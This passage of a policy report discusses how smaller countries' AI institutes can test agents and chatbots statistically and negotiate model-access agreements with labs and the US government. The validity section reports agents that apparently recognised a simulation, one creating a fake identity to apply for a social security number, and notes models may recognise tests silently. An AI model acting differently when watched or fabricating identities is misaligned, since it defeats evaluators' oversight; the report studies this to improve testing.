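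Baek and colleagues ran most of the tools, including a database, a file system and a code repository, on their own machines. The agents could therefore make mistakes without affecting anyone, and the testers could change dates in the data to suit each scenario. They left irrelevant files in place because real offices have them and a careful agent should ignore them. A second model played the user and answered the agent's questions. The testers couldn't easily copy the messaging service Slack, so they connected the agents to a real workspace. An institute shouldn't connect agents it is testing to a real population register or payments system.

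Each task had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria for whether the agent did the job and handled data safely. The testers made these as factual as they could, since a criterion like "No API keys were disclosed in any email" is easier to judge than whether the agent disclosed anything sensitive. They also checked what the agent did at every step, since it might not mention a leak in its final message.

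The method scores correctness and safety separately. The usual mistake is to take an incompetent agent for a safe one. Suppose a task has ten safety criteria, eight of which concern emails, and the agent crashes before sending any. Those eight don't apply, so if the agent meets the other two, its safety score is 100%. Baek and colleagues therefore also recorded how often criteria didn't apply, and any institute using this method should do the same.

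Testing agents comes last because it takes the most engineering, and small faults in the simulated tools can affect the results. In the Network's 2025 exercise, a simulated version of the code-sharing site GitHub didn't accept some common search commands. Agents kept using them anyway, so the test partly measured a fault in the tool.

### What the Network asks of an automated test

The guidance from the Seoul meeting, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* on automated evaluation, mainly covers capability tests that use existing questions and are scored by software. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards, agents or a model's usual behaviour, or explain how to write new tests. Most of an importing country's questions concern these omitted topics, but much of the advice is still useful.

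Before testing, evaluators should write down the test's purpose, define what they are measuring, and explain why the questions measure it. They should read some of the questions and consider whether models may have seen them in training. During the test, they should ask each question several times, apply the same scoring rules to every model, and have people check a sample of the automated scores. They should keep full logs, including the model's version and settings and whether its safeguards were on. They should report the results with a margin of error.

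Free software such as Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot makes the logging fairly easy. Three other requirements will be harder for a small team.

Evaluators who adjust their instructions to get better answers should do so on one set of questions and report results from another. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and 20–30% for the final result. A team that needs 430 questions for its result would then need between about 1,400 and 2,150 in total. A team that tests a product with its normal settings can use a much smaller adjustment set.

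**Human checks.** A team that can easily check automated marks in English may have only one colleague who reads Telugu.

Others can't repeat a test without knowing its questions, but publishing the questions lets developers train on them. Canada's institute recommends being open about purpose and methods while withholding sensitive details. For a language test, that could mean publishing a tenth of the prompts and sharing the rest privately with partners.

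The Network does not specify which requirements a small team should put first, or whether versions of a test that need fewer resources count as good practice. A small team could reasonably keep the logs, human checks and margins of error, and spend less time adjusting the instructions it gives the model. Adjusting them matters most for measuring a model's maximum ability, which is seldom an importing country's main question.

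### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose 5% of a model's answers in English are unsafe, and an institute wants to know whether the rate in another language is 10%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the rates are really the same, which is the significance level. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, which is the power. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of prompts, n, in each language:

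n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.10 and p̄ is their average, 0.075. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The numerator is about 1.085 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 434. Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch (2007), in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, got 433 with the same percentages when planning a hypothetical study of broken ankles.

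Ten languages, including English, therefore need about 4,300 answers. At three minutes each, that is 215 hours of review, or roughly three working days if each language has one reviewer. A second reviewer for every answer would double the hours.

The table shows how the numbers change with the design.

| Design | Prompts per language | Human review for ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts in each language, 5% against 10% | 430 | 215 hours |
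| The same, but 5% against 7.5% | 1,470 | 735 hours |
| The same prompts translated, with half the English failures recurring | 310 | 155 hours |
| Different prompts, with a stricter standard because there are nine comparisons | 720 | 360 hours |
| An imperfect automated judge | 1,060 | 100 hours to check the judge |

Detecting small differences takes many test tasks. An evaluation with 156 tasks per language, as in the Network's 2025 exercise, would detect a rise from 5% to 10% only about four times in ten if each language had different tasks.

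Translating the same prompts helps because some are risky in any language. A prompt that fails in both languages, or in neither, says nothing about the difference between them. The calculation therefore depends on d, the share of prompts with different results:

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − 0.05²)]² ÷ 0.05²

This is a version of McNemar's formula, which *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* used to plan a comparison of two medical screening tests in Nairobi. If half the English failures recur in the other language, 2.5% of prompts fail only in English and 7.5% fail only in the other language. The share that fail in just one language, d, is then 0.10, and n is about 310. If failures in the two languages are unrelated, d is 0.14 and using translated prompts does not reduce the sample size needed.

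Translated prompts give a less precise average across all the languages than the same number of independent questions would, because versions of the same question are related. Miller examined a maths test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. The correct margin of error was almost twice as wide as the one calculated by treating all 2,500 versions as independent.

Comparing nine languages with English also produces more false alarms. If the comparisons were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one, even if the model performed equally well in every language. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing test results, found that a third of the gaps between adjacent entries on one public ranking weren't significant after a correction for this problem. The institute could use 720 prompts per language and a stricter standard, but it would often be cheaper to run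 the ordinary test first, then repeat it with new prompts in English and any language that looks worse.

An automated judge saves reading time but blurs the result. Suppose it catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. True rates of 5% and 10% would then appear as 8.75% and 12.5%. The gap is smaller, so the team needs about 1,060 prompts per language. If it knows how often the judge is wrong, it can correct the rates with a method described by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For unsafe answers, the formula is:

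true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

To estimate the judge's errors, people have to mark some of the same answers. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it took about 200 human-marked answers to get an error range less than ten points wide, however many answers the judge marked. That is too wide to confirm a five-point gap. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a random 200 would include only about ten unsafe ones, so the team would need to add others that people had already judged unsafe. A country with one or two languages should probably have people read all 430 answers in each, and use a judge only to find the worst ones quickly.

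### Threats to validity

Seah and colleagues report that uneven translation made the safety results of the Network's 2025 exercise less reliable. To catch poor translations, a second native speaker could read each translated prompt without seeing the English and describe the request. If the description doesn't match the original, the team should rewrite the prompt or drop it from both languages. The team should also write some prompts directly in the local language and report those results separately.

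In the same exercise, the automated judges were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The developer of one judge claimed support only for English.

A weak judge can make a model appear to have a safety problem it doesn't have. If the judge above wrongly flagged 10% of safe answers in Telugu but 5% in English, a model with a true rate of 5% in both languages would appear to have rates of 13.5% in Telugu and 8.75% in English. Evaluators can correct for this by measuring the judge's errors separately in each language. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections based on few human-marked answers can be unstable, and that no correction fully makes up for a poor judge. If the judge is poor in Telugu, people should mark the Telugu answers.

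Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English cases in which an agent seemed to know it was in a simulation. One agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly". In a real office, it might have refused, or complied without giving the advice.

Realistic tools help keep a model from recognising a test. Baek and colleagues hid file paths and web addresses that would have revealed a test machine, though their agents still sometimes noticed they were being tested. Evaluators should report how often this happens, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so an institute should also compare its results with incident reports once a product is in use.

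**Evaluation results can quickly become outdated.** Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5. An institute that began a careful two-month study of Fable 5 at its release would have had about a month to use the results before Fable 5.1 arrived. A product can also change without a new model, for example when a hospital connects it to another database.

The institute should ask hospitals and banks to report changes to their AI products, and keep a private set of prompts that it can rerun within a day of any change. Singapore AISI also recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a fuller test. A hundred prompts would reliably detect a rise in unsafe answers from 5% to about 18%, but not a rise to 10%. That may be enough for a chatbot that gives museum opening hours, but a product that handles prescriptions needs the full test again.

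## Writing an agreement that survives a change of policy

A smaller partner with a speciality and a way of testing still has to get its side of the exchange in writing. The officials who agree to it may leave or change their minds, so the terms need to be clear enough for their successors to follow. Governments and labs have published several texts negotiators can borrow from, although most are vaguer than their announcements suggest.

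### Four existing texts

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. The UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists what the two institutes "intend to" do: develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as laws and contracts allow. AISI announced the memorandum as an agreement to "share model access", but the official summary doesn't mention model access. A lab's contract with one institute could also stop that institute from sharing information with the other. A country that wants the same terms should ask to see the memorandum itself.

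In December 2025, Britain's technology department (DSIT) signed a broad agreement with Google DeepMind. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (DSIT, 2025) runs for 36 months and promises AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. AISI has a separate research memorandum with the company. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and ideas, joint publications, and early work on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI's economic effects. Google DeepMind (2025) also lists research on social and emotional effects. Having separate agreements for research and access is worth copying, because the research can continue if access becomes politically difficult.

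Anthropic published four commitments to the US government on 30 June 2026, the day the export controls ended:

1. It will give designated agencies early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test.
2. It will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
3. It will set up joint research teams and provide "a significant compute allocation".
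4. It will work with the government and other labs on a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic did not specify a number of days or an amount of computing power. American officials can probably accept that, since Lutnick kept the power to reimpose controls if the company broke its word. A smaller partner has no such power, so it needs more precise wording.

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on compatible security standards and hold regular exchanges on AI capabilities, risks and testing methods. They will also share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) for sensitive reports. They promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Innovation,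 Science and Economic Development Canada published the same text as *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

The two governments gave no dates or budget and did not mention access to models. Britain could not easily promise Canada access to models that belong to American labs. Judging by the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), Britain's May 2026 memorandum with Australia covers similar topics. The overview does not mention access either.

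### Which models, when, and in what version

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that labs decide access case by case, so a new partner has no standard terms to work from. The partner should first settle which models the agreement covers. Google DeepMind promised access to "its frontier models" without defining them, so the company can decide which models count. Anthropic's commitment covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. That definition suits American officials, but it might exclude the cheaper model that a Kenyan clinic uses.

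A partner gains most from a definition it can check for itself. For example, the agreement could cover every model for which the lab publishes a system card, including some that the lab never sells to the public, such as Mythos 5.1.

The agreement needs to state how many days before release the partner will get access. Anthropic promises access "before broad release", but a lab could satisfy that wording by handing over a model the afternoon before launch. The wording also sets no deadline for a model that only selected organisations ever receive. A partner would do better to count the days back from when the lab first supplies the model to any outside customer. Labs will resist, because they often don't know their launch dates far in advance.

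If US officials insist on testing a model first, their review could use up the partner's time. The partner bears any delay if its access starts only when the American review ends. If the agreement instead guarantees the partner a set number of days before launch, the lab has to absorb the delay, perhaps by postponing the release. A reasonable compromise is to let the partner make up lost days after launch, using the same version it would have tested beforehand.

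The partner also has to specify which version of the model it needs, because "technical access" could mean anything from an ordinary programming interface to a model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic has promised American testers access to both its models and its safeguards, which lets them study the two separately. A lab takes less risk if it supplies only the version it plans to sell, and that is the version a partner needs for language tests. A partner working on biological risk needs a version with reduced safeguards and should expect stricter security rules in return.

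### Who sees the results

Labs prefer to keep results within the testing institute. But if the institute can't tell the health ministry about a fault, hospitals may buy the faulty product. The agreement should name the ministries that can see results. The British and American wording on laws and contracts is flexible, but it gives a lab's lawyers a lot of influence over what the institutes can share.

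Security rules can shut people out too. Five Eyes channels suit Britain and Canada, which already have cleared staff and secure systems. They are less useful to Singapore or Kenya, and a British tester may be unable to pass on a warning received through them. A partner with few cleared staff could ask for two levels of security, so that only findings about weapons or serious hacking need a secure channel. The Google DeepMind agreement also bars the two sides from processing personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. A partner that tests with hospital records would need to remove patients' details first or negotiate such an agreement.

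Publication matters more to a smaller partner than to a lab, because the partner uses published findings to show that it is useful. The research memorandum with Google DeepMind provides for joint publications, which give both sides credit but may let either delay a paper. A veto would protect the lab best, but the partner could instead offer the lab 60 days to fix a fault before publishing the findings and naming the model. The partner could also ask to be credited in the system card, as AISI is.

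### Deliveries and interruptions

The joint test in the 2024 memorandum is one of the few promises in these texts that can be counted. A deadline mainly helps whoever receives the work, but it also lets a reliable institute show that it is reliable. The partner's deadline should run from the day it gets working access, because with a fixed calendar date, a lab that supplies the model three weeks late could put the partner in breach.

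None of the four published texts covers an intervention by another government. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU and Anthropic agreed in early June to give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5. Within days, the American order barred foreigners from the model.

No wording could have prevented that, since the order took effect immediately. But an agreement can require the lab to tell the partner what happened, pause the partner's duties, and restore the lost testing time later. This also helps labs, because their foreign partners know in advance what to expect.

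### Why the texts don't bind

The Google DeepMind memorandum describes itself as voluntary and not legally binding, and creates no financial commitments. The 2024 summary lists intentions rather than obligations. Ministers can sign such texts quickly. Parliament learned of the 2024 memorandum two weeks after the signing, through the written statement *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024). A treaty would take much longer, and the models that prompted it could be obsolete before it took effect. Labs also don't want a government to sue them over a changed launch date.

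The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, shows how little a non-binding text can protect. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) claimed that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between CAISI and AISI. The full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, mentions measurement, standards, a better understanding of advanced models and staff exchanges, but not joint tests or access to models.

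If the two governments couldn't agree on an end date for the US-UK technology agreement, either could leave with 180 days' notice. But the agreement would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal, and the United States suspended it after 88 days. British officials said this followed American demands for trade concessions outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The notice period didn't prevent the suspension, because the United States could pause the agreement without formally leaving it.

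This is better evidence of American bargaining than anything in the access restrictions of 2026, though the United States withheld a broad technology deal rather than early access to models. The United States doesn't seem to have got what it wanted quickly. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reports that talks resumed in February but that the deal had been only partly revived by late October. Britain had kept its tax on large digital companies, although ministers were willing to discuss it, and the two sides had still not agreed on online safety rules.

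Neither government seems to have announced an end to the 2024 memorandum, and the 2025 deal states that it isn't intended to affect existing agreements. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 while the wider deal was stalled. The working relationship seems to have lasted because both institutes found it useful. But agreements between other parts of the two governments offer little protection. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) described a new partnership between the British and American defence ministries on 23 September, the day before news broke of the hold on AISI's testing.

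Some partners have good reasons to prefer a non-binding agreement. It lets a small institute stop sending results if its access ends, change what it studies when models improve, and avoid a legal dispute with a company that has far more lawyers.

A binding contract might help in some cases. It wouldn't have let Anthropic ignore the June export order, but in September the White House only made a request. A lab with a contractual duty to AISI would have had a reason to decline, or at least to ask for a formal order. The White House might then have issued one, and a lab that foresaw this might refuse to sign the contract.

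### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's test results instead of repeating the tests. Rasser wants Congress to create an independent AI security agency whose reviews allies could accept. The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release, with outside validation and written findings. For an urgent threat, it could carry out a 72-hour review and impose a temporary restriction. It would then have to issue a full written decision within 30 days, or the restriction would lapse.

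The agency would also have milder options than a ban, such as requiring a patch or closer monitoring. Courts could review its orders. Such rules would make a sudden cut-off less likely for a foreign customer or institute, and would limit how long it could last.

Rasser concedes that allies are looking for ways around the United States because its export decisions have become unpredictable. He thinks they might still join, since they mostly use American models and joining would spare their companies repeated reviews. He would start with recognition of security evaluations, then common test standards, and leave export controls until last.

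Trade policy offers a small opening for this. The German Marshall Fund notes that the United States and the EU have committed to pursue mutual recognition in cybersecurity, and suggests using that commitment as the basis for a forum on AI export control disputes. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) considers a grand transatlantic AI agreement unfeasible for now and recommends modest steps to improve understanding. Britain and Canada also mention recognition, but of security practices, which is a much smaller commitment than accepting each other's verdict on a model.

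The case against recognition begins with the quality of the American process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Brennan Center asked in June who would have the final say on whether a model is safe to release. A foreign government that accepted American findings would be relying on tests it couldn't inspect.

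The federation proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards. That would help, but a single review can still miss a problem, and every country that relied on the review would miss it too.

Recognition could also be a poor trade for a country without a frontier lab. The United States would save its companies a foreign review of every new model. The partner would get American acceptance of its own findings, but it has no frontier models to export. It might also give up tests that an American review wouldn't replace, such as those in its own language. American officials also have reason to hesitate, because recognising a foreign finding could give another government influence over the launch of an American model.

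A narrower version seems more promising. The partner could accept American test results on hacking, while the labs and CAISI accept the partner's test results in its own languages. Both sides would first need common methods, which the Network's guidance only partly provides.

An agreement could also recognise qualified testers instead of governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service certify testing firms.

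### A model exchange

Take the hypothetical country of five million people whose institute specialises in language failures in healthcare. It could offer a lab these terms:

1. Each year, the institute chooses up to four models from those for which the lab publishes a system card.
2. The lab provides the launch version of each one at least 21 days before any outside customer gets it.
3. The institute sends its results within 14 days of getting working access, with examples of every serious fault.
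4. The lab replies within 10 days and explains whether and when it will fix each fault.
5. The institute can show the results to the health ministry and public hospitals immediately, and can publish them after 60 days. It keeps its test questions.
6. Only named staff use the model, on computers that both sides have approved. Neither side sends the other patients' data.
7. The lab gives 30 days' notice before it suspends access by its own choice. If a government orders or asks it to suspend access, it tells the institute within one working day, unless the law forbids this.
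8. The institute owes no results during a suspension. Afterwards, the lab makes up the lost days, even if the model is already on sale.
9. Each side names an office and a deputy to handle the agreement. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

The 14-day deadline is realistic. The institute would have to read answers to 430 prompts in English and 430 in the national language, which would take 43 hours at three minutes an answer. Two bilingual reviewers could finish in about three working days if the translations were ready. The lab would then have at least a week before launch to fix the worst faults or warn hospitals.

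Labs will probably object most to the 21 days. The institute could accept ten working days, which is what METR got for Mythos 5.1, and deliver its results in six. It should give up time before it gives up the term on suspensions, because language faults are fairly easy to handle after launch, but an unexplained cut-off is hard to handle.

The US government isn't a party to this exchange but could still stop it. The institute could therefore offer to share its results with CAISI for as long as access continues, in return for a letter naming the office that would handle any request to suspend access. The results would help American models sell abroad, which is one of CAISI's stated aims. The letter wouldn't prevent a suspension, but the institute would know which office to contact.

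Nobody could enforce most of these terms in court, so the exchange would last only as long as both sides wanted another round. A lab that withheld a model would lose the results for it, and an institute that delivered late might not get another model. The institute also never hands over its questions, so the lab can't easily copy its speciality and end the exchange. But if the lab doesn't value the results, the exchange will end however the agreement is worded.

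### How agreements fail

**Access comes too late.** The early sign is that the institute learns of a launch from the news, or gets a model too few days before launch to finish its tests. An institute should record how many days it gets with each model and complain the first time there are too few, because a second short period may start to look normal.

**Nobody can use the results.** Testers may find a serious fault that the hospital's technical staff aren't cleared to read about. An institute can catch this problem early by sending a harmless practice report through the agreed channel. If the report takes a month to reach the right person, or arrives with the useful parts removed, the rules need to change before anyone has to send a real warning.

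Cooperation is fragile when it depends on a few officials. Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the ministers who signed the 2024 memorandum, had both left office within ten months. A warning sign is that messages go unanswered when one person is on holiday. Deputies and written records help, as do regular meetings between technical staff, who often stay longer than their ministers.

**The partner has duties but gets little back.** This is usually visible in the draft. If the partner "will deliver" by a set date while the other side "intends to explore", only the partner has made a commitment. After two rounds, the partner should list what it has received that an ordinary customer couldn't buy. If the list is empty, it should withhold the third set of results until the lab supplies the next model.

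## Using other sources of leverage and acting with other countries

Testing work hasn't yet brought smaller partners much access to unreleased models, so a negotiator has good reason to ask what else the country can bargain with. A few countries supply things that American AI companies can't easily do without, such as the machines that make advanced chips. Others have cheap electricity, large markets or close intelligence ties. But most of these are worth far more than a few weeks' head start on a model, so it's hard to believe that a country would withhold them just to get early access.

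### Parts of the chip supply chain

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the fast memory that AI chips need. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also lists optics, wafers, materials and production equipment that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply to American industry.

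If the Dutch government blocked ASML's exports until Dutch testers got early access to American models, ASML would lose sales immediately. The United States would feel the loss slowly, because the machines already in factories would keep running for some time. Washington could also retaliate, since ASML makes light sources for its machines in California and American export rules already reach some chip equipment made abroad with American technology. The Dutch wouldn't do this over a testing arrangement, so American officials probably wouldn't believe a threat to do it.

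The same threat would be easier to believe if the United States had cut the Netherlands off from every frontier model for a year, because the Dutch would then have much more to win back. A position in the chip supply chain is therefore more useful for protecting against a long, general cut-off than for obtaining early access.

Brookings advises against using these positions as threats, because that would invite the confrontation smaller countries want to avoid. It expects some American reaction even to a friendly coalition. Washington could attach conditions to sales of advanced chips, tighten the rules for cloud computing, use security relationships to discourage participation, or invoke its national security powers over semiconductor trade.

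Most countries have no such position and can't get one quickly. Taiwan's position owes a lot to investments it made in the early 1980s. Chatham House calls it an open question which companies will be the TSMCs and ASMLs of the 2030s, so a country that starts now would be betting heavily on how the technology develops.

### Data centres, customers, data and intelligence

Norway and Canada have plenty of hydroelectric power for data centres, and the United Arab Emirates has land and capital. In return for hosting a data centre, a country could ask for its institute to get models a set number of days before launch. Before construction, the lab can go to another country. Afterwards it has spent billions on the site, but a government that cut off the power would frighten away other investors. The best time to ask is just before the host grants planning permission or a grid connection, when the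 lab wants a quick answer. The main risk is that a neighbour with equally cheap power asks for nothing.

Hosting a data centre doesn't free a country from American control either. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Brookings points out that this leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction.

The European Union has the strongest position as a market. Brookings credits access to that market with changing how large American technology companies behave, although Leicht thinks this leverage has recently started to fail. A small country's threat to ban a popular model altogether isn't very believable, because its own companies would suffer. A narrower condition is much more believable. For example, a health ministry could refuse to buy a model for hospitals until its institute has tested it. At worst, hospitals would use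 the older model for another month, and the ministry has an obvious reason to keep its word. The lab may not care about one small health service, but it might care about eight that set the same condition. American officials could still object to the condition as a burden on American products.

**Industrial data** from factories, power stations and ports could help labs train models for physical work. Germany, Japan and South Korea have a lot of it, and Leicht also names Israel and Singapore as well placed. Companies mostly keep such data to themselves already, so a threat to withhold it is believable but would take nothing away from the labs. The data therefore works better as an offer. A government would first have to persuade the companies that own it, and they might agree to a method that trains a shared model without moving the raw data off-site.

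**Intelligence ties** are the least useful as a threat. Australia hosts the Pine Gap satellite ground station, and Norway watches Russian forces in the Arctic. Either country would risk its own security by withholding intelligence over an AI test. The ties may help a partner show that it can keep secrets, but they don't guarantee access, as Britain found in September. Leicht notes that some American policy writers have questioned sharing advanced AI even within the Five Eyes.

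### Does the answer depend on how AI develops?

People who advise smaller countries disagree partly because they expect different things from the technology. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), bases the choice of strategy on how fast the best models improve and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or otherwise cheap ones. Each variable can be high or low, which gives four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

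Supply-chain leverage is most valuable in Chokepoint World, a scenario in which progress is fast and one company or a small group pulls far ahead with systems that others can't copy. Labs learn to stop rivals from training on their models' answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips, so it has both the means and the motive to keep the best models from foreigners. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that some countries' best option is a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. They think such positions are useful in almost every scenario.

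The other combinations of speed and gap make early access less valuable or give a country more time to find a substitute. If the gap between frontier and open-weight models is small, an institute can soon test an open-weight model of similar ability. A country then loses little by being refused access if progress is slow, but even a short wait may be too long if progress is fast. If the gap is large and progress is slow, the United States has something worth withholding, but its partners have years to respond.

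It isn't clear which of these is closest to reality. AISI's measurements of hacking ability suggested a small gap, but Kimi K3's later results suggested a larger one. A country is betting on a large gap if it gives up everything for early access, and on a small one if it relies entirely on open models.

### Adoption, bottlenecks or a shared model

Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, want smaller countries to concentrate on using imported models to improve their governments and economies, which they see as the one race these countries can still win. But a country that rebuilds its public services around American models would be hurt more if it lost access to them. Leicht and Ball recognize this risk, and the Foundation for American Innovation's summary of the paper lists what arrangements could durably guarantee access as the first of four open questions. Singapore's experience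 suggests that heavy use alone doesn't guarantee it.

Leicht's essay on bottlenecks suggests that Germany or Japan could modernise their industry, offer that capacity to the United States in its competition with China, and ask for secure access to models in return. If AI multiplies what an economy can already produce, the United States gains more from it when its allies have more factories. Forethought similarly argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China, but admits that it is hard to make sure they are rewarded. American officials may expect the allies to help anyway, because the allies fear China too.

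In an interview introduced by Reed, Leicht also makes a much more ambitious proposal, that a group of allied democracies build their own frontier models at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. The bottleneck essay advises countries not to enter a race they can't win, but that advice is mainly about countries acting alone. The proposal would cost $125 billion a year, which is less than a fifth of the $700 billion or more that five American companies expect to invest in 2026, but far more than Europe has found so far. The EU's planned AI gigafactories would cost about €30 billion, most of which is supposed to come from private investors.

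Brookings prefers a more modest kind of pooling. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share what needs scale, such as computing power, some large training runs and testing, but each would keep control of how it uses the results. They would focus on services such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as its price. Even this would cost several hundred billion dollars, while Brookings thinks the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions.

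A testing institute could benefit from part of this plan before the rest is in place. Shared computers and secure premises for testing would cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs and would give every member a better fallback if negotiations fail.

Some advisers accept dependence and try to make it safer. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment with one of the two AI superpowers as one of four approaches. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* proposes a version of this approach for Australia. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra replies that this kind of leverage is still dependence.

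Caffarra's objection is strong where a country's asset is useful only inside an American system. A data centre full of Nvidia chips that runs American models gives its host little to fall back on after a quarrel. The objection is weaker for ASML, because the Americans would also need years to replace what they lost. A negotiator can test any proposed asset by asking what it would be worth just after relations broke down. Electricity, for example, would keep much of its value because other customers want it.

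In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates can no longer realistically hope to influence how American and Chinese labs develop their models, and that they lose credibility by trying. He wants them to make sure that their own countries use AI well. This advice suits an institute that tests hospital products in its own language, since that work requires little leverage. It doesn't help much with biological misuse, because a pathogen made abroad with a model's help can cross any border.

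### Why countries find it hard to act together

If no single partner has much leverage, several might have more together, but each has a reason to free-ride on the others. Suppose ten countries are deciding whether to refuse an American demand, using invented numbers. Each country that refuses loses 4, because its testers go without models for a while. Each refusal also softens the American terms, which is worth 1 to each of the ten countries. If everyone refuses, each country gains 10 and loses 4, for a net gain of 6. But a country that quietly accepts while the other nine refuse gains 9 and loses nothing. If all ten reason this way, nobody refuses and they all get 0.

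Something like this may have happened when the Trump administration imposed 50% tariffs on Brazil over the trial of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026), most American allies stayed silent. Some may not have wanted to defend Brazil, but any ally that spoke up would have risked tariffs of its own for a benefit that went mostly to others.

Joint testing has a milder version of the problem, because a country that does none of the work can still read the Network's published results. Members could share details, such as the test questions and the names of the models, only with countries that contributed. Countries that plan to refuse something together could agree that none of them has to act until enough have signed, so that no country is exposed on its own.

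Even without free riders, some countries gain more from joining than others. Suppose two partners each hold something the United States wants, and getting what it wants is worth 12 to the United States. All three start with nothing and split any gains evenly in each negotiation.

| What the United States needs | Each partner gets if they negotiate separately | Each partner gets if they negotiate together |
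|---|---|---|
| Either partner's contribution | 0 | 3 |
| Both partners' contributions | 4 | 3 |

If the United States needs only one of the two partners' contributions, it can turn down one partner and use the other, so neither has any bargaining power alone. If they negotiate together, they are the only supplier and can get half of the 12. If the United States needs both contributions, each partner can block the deal, and they do better negotiating separately. A group is therefore most useful to countries that could replace each other, such as two with French-speaking testers. The Netherlands, whose chipmaking machines nobody can replace, has the least to gain from joining a group, although it is the member the others would most want.

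The table also shows why Washington may like to deal with partners one at a time. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* describes this as President Trump's preferred approach and says it gives the United States more leverage than talks with a united bloc would. American officials also have less tactical reasons, since partners differ in how well they protect secrets, each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and one government can usually decide faster than ten.

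The United States does form groups when it can lead them. Its Pax Silica initiative on AI supply chains has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling countries they couldn't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was apparently aimed at a new Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but the draft doesn't name China, and Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a group of American allies. Nobody outside the department seems to know whether it sent the letter. A new testing group should still be ready to explain why it doesn't conflict with Pax Silica.

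### The meetings of September 2026

Smaller countries made several attempts to organise on AI safety in September. Canada convened ministers on 18 September. Three days later, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which warns that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

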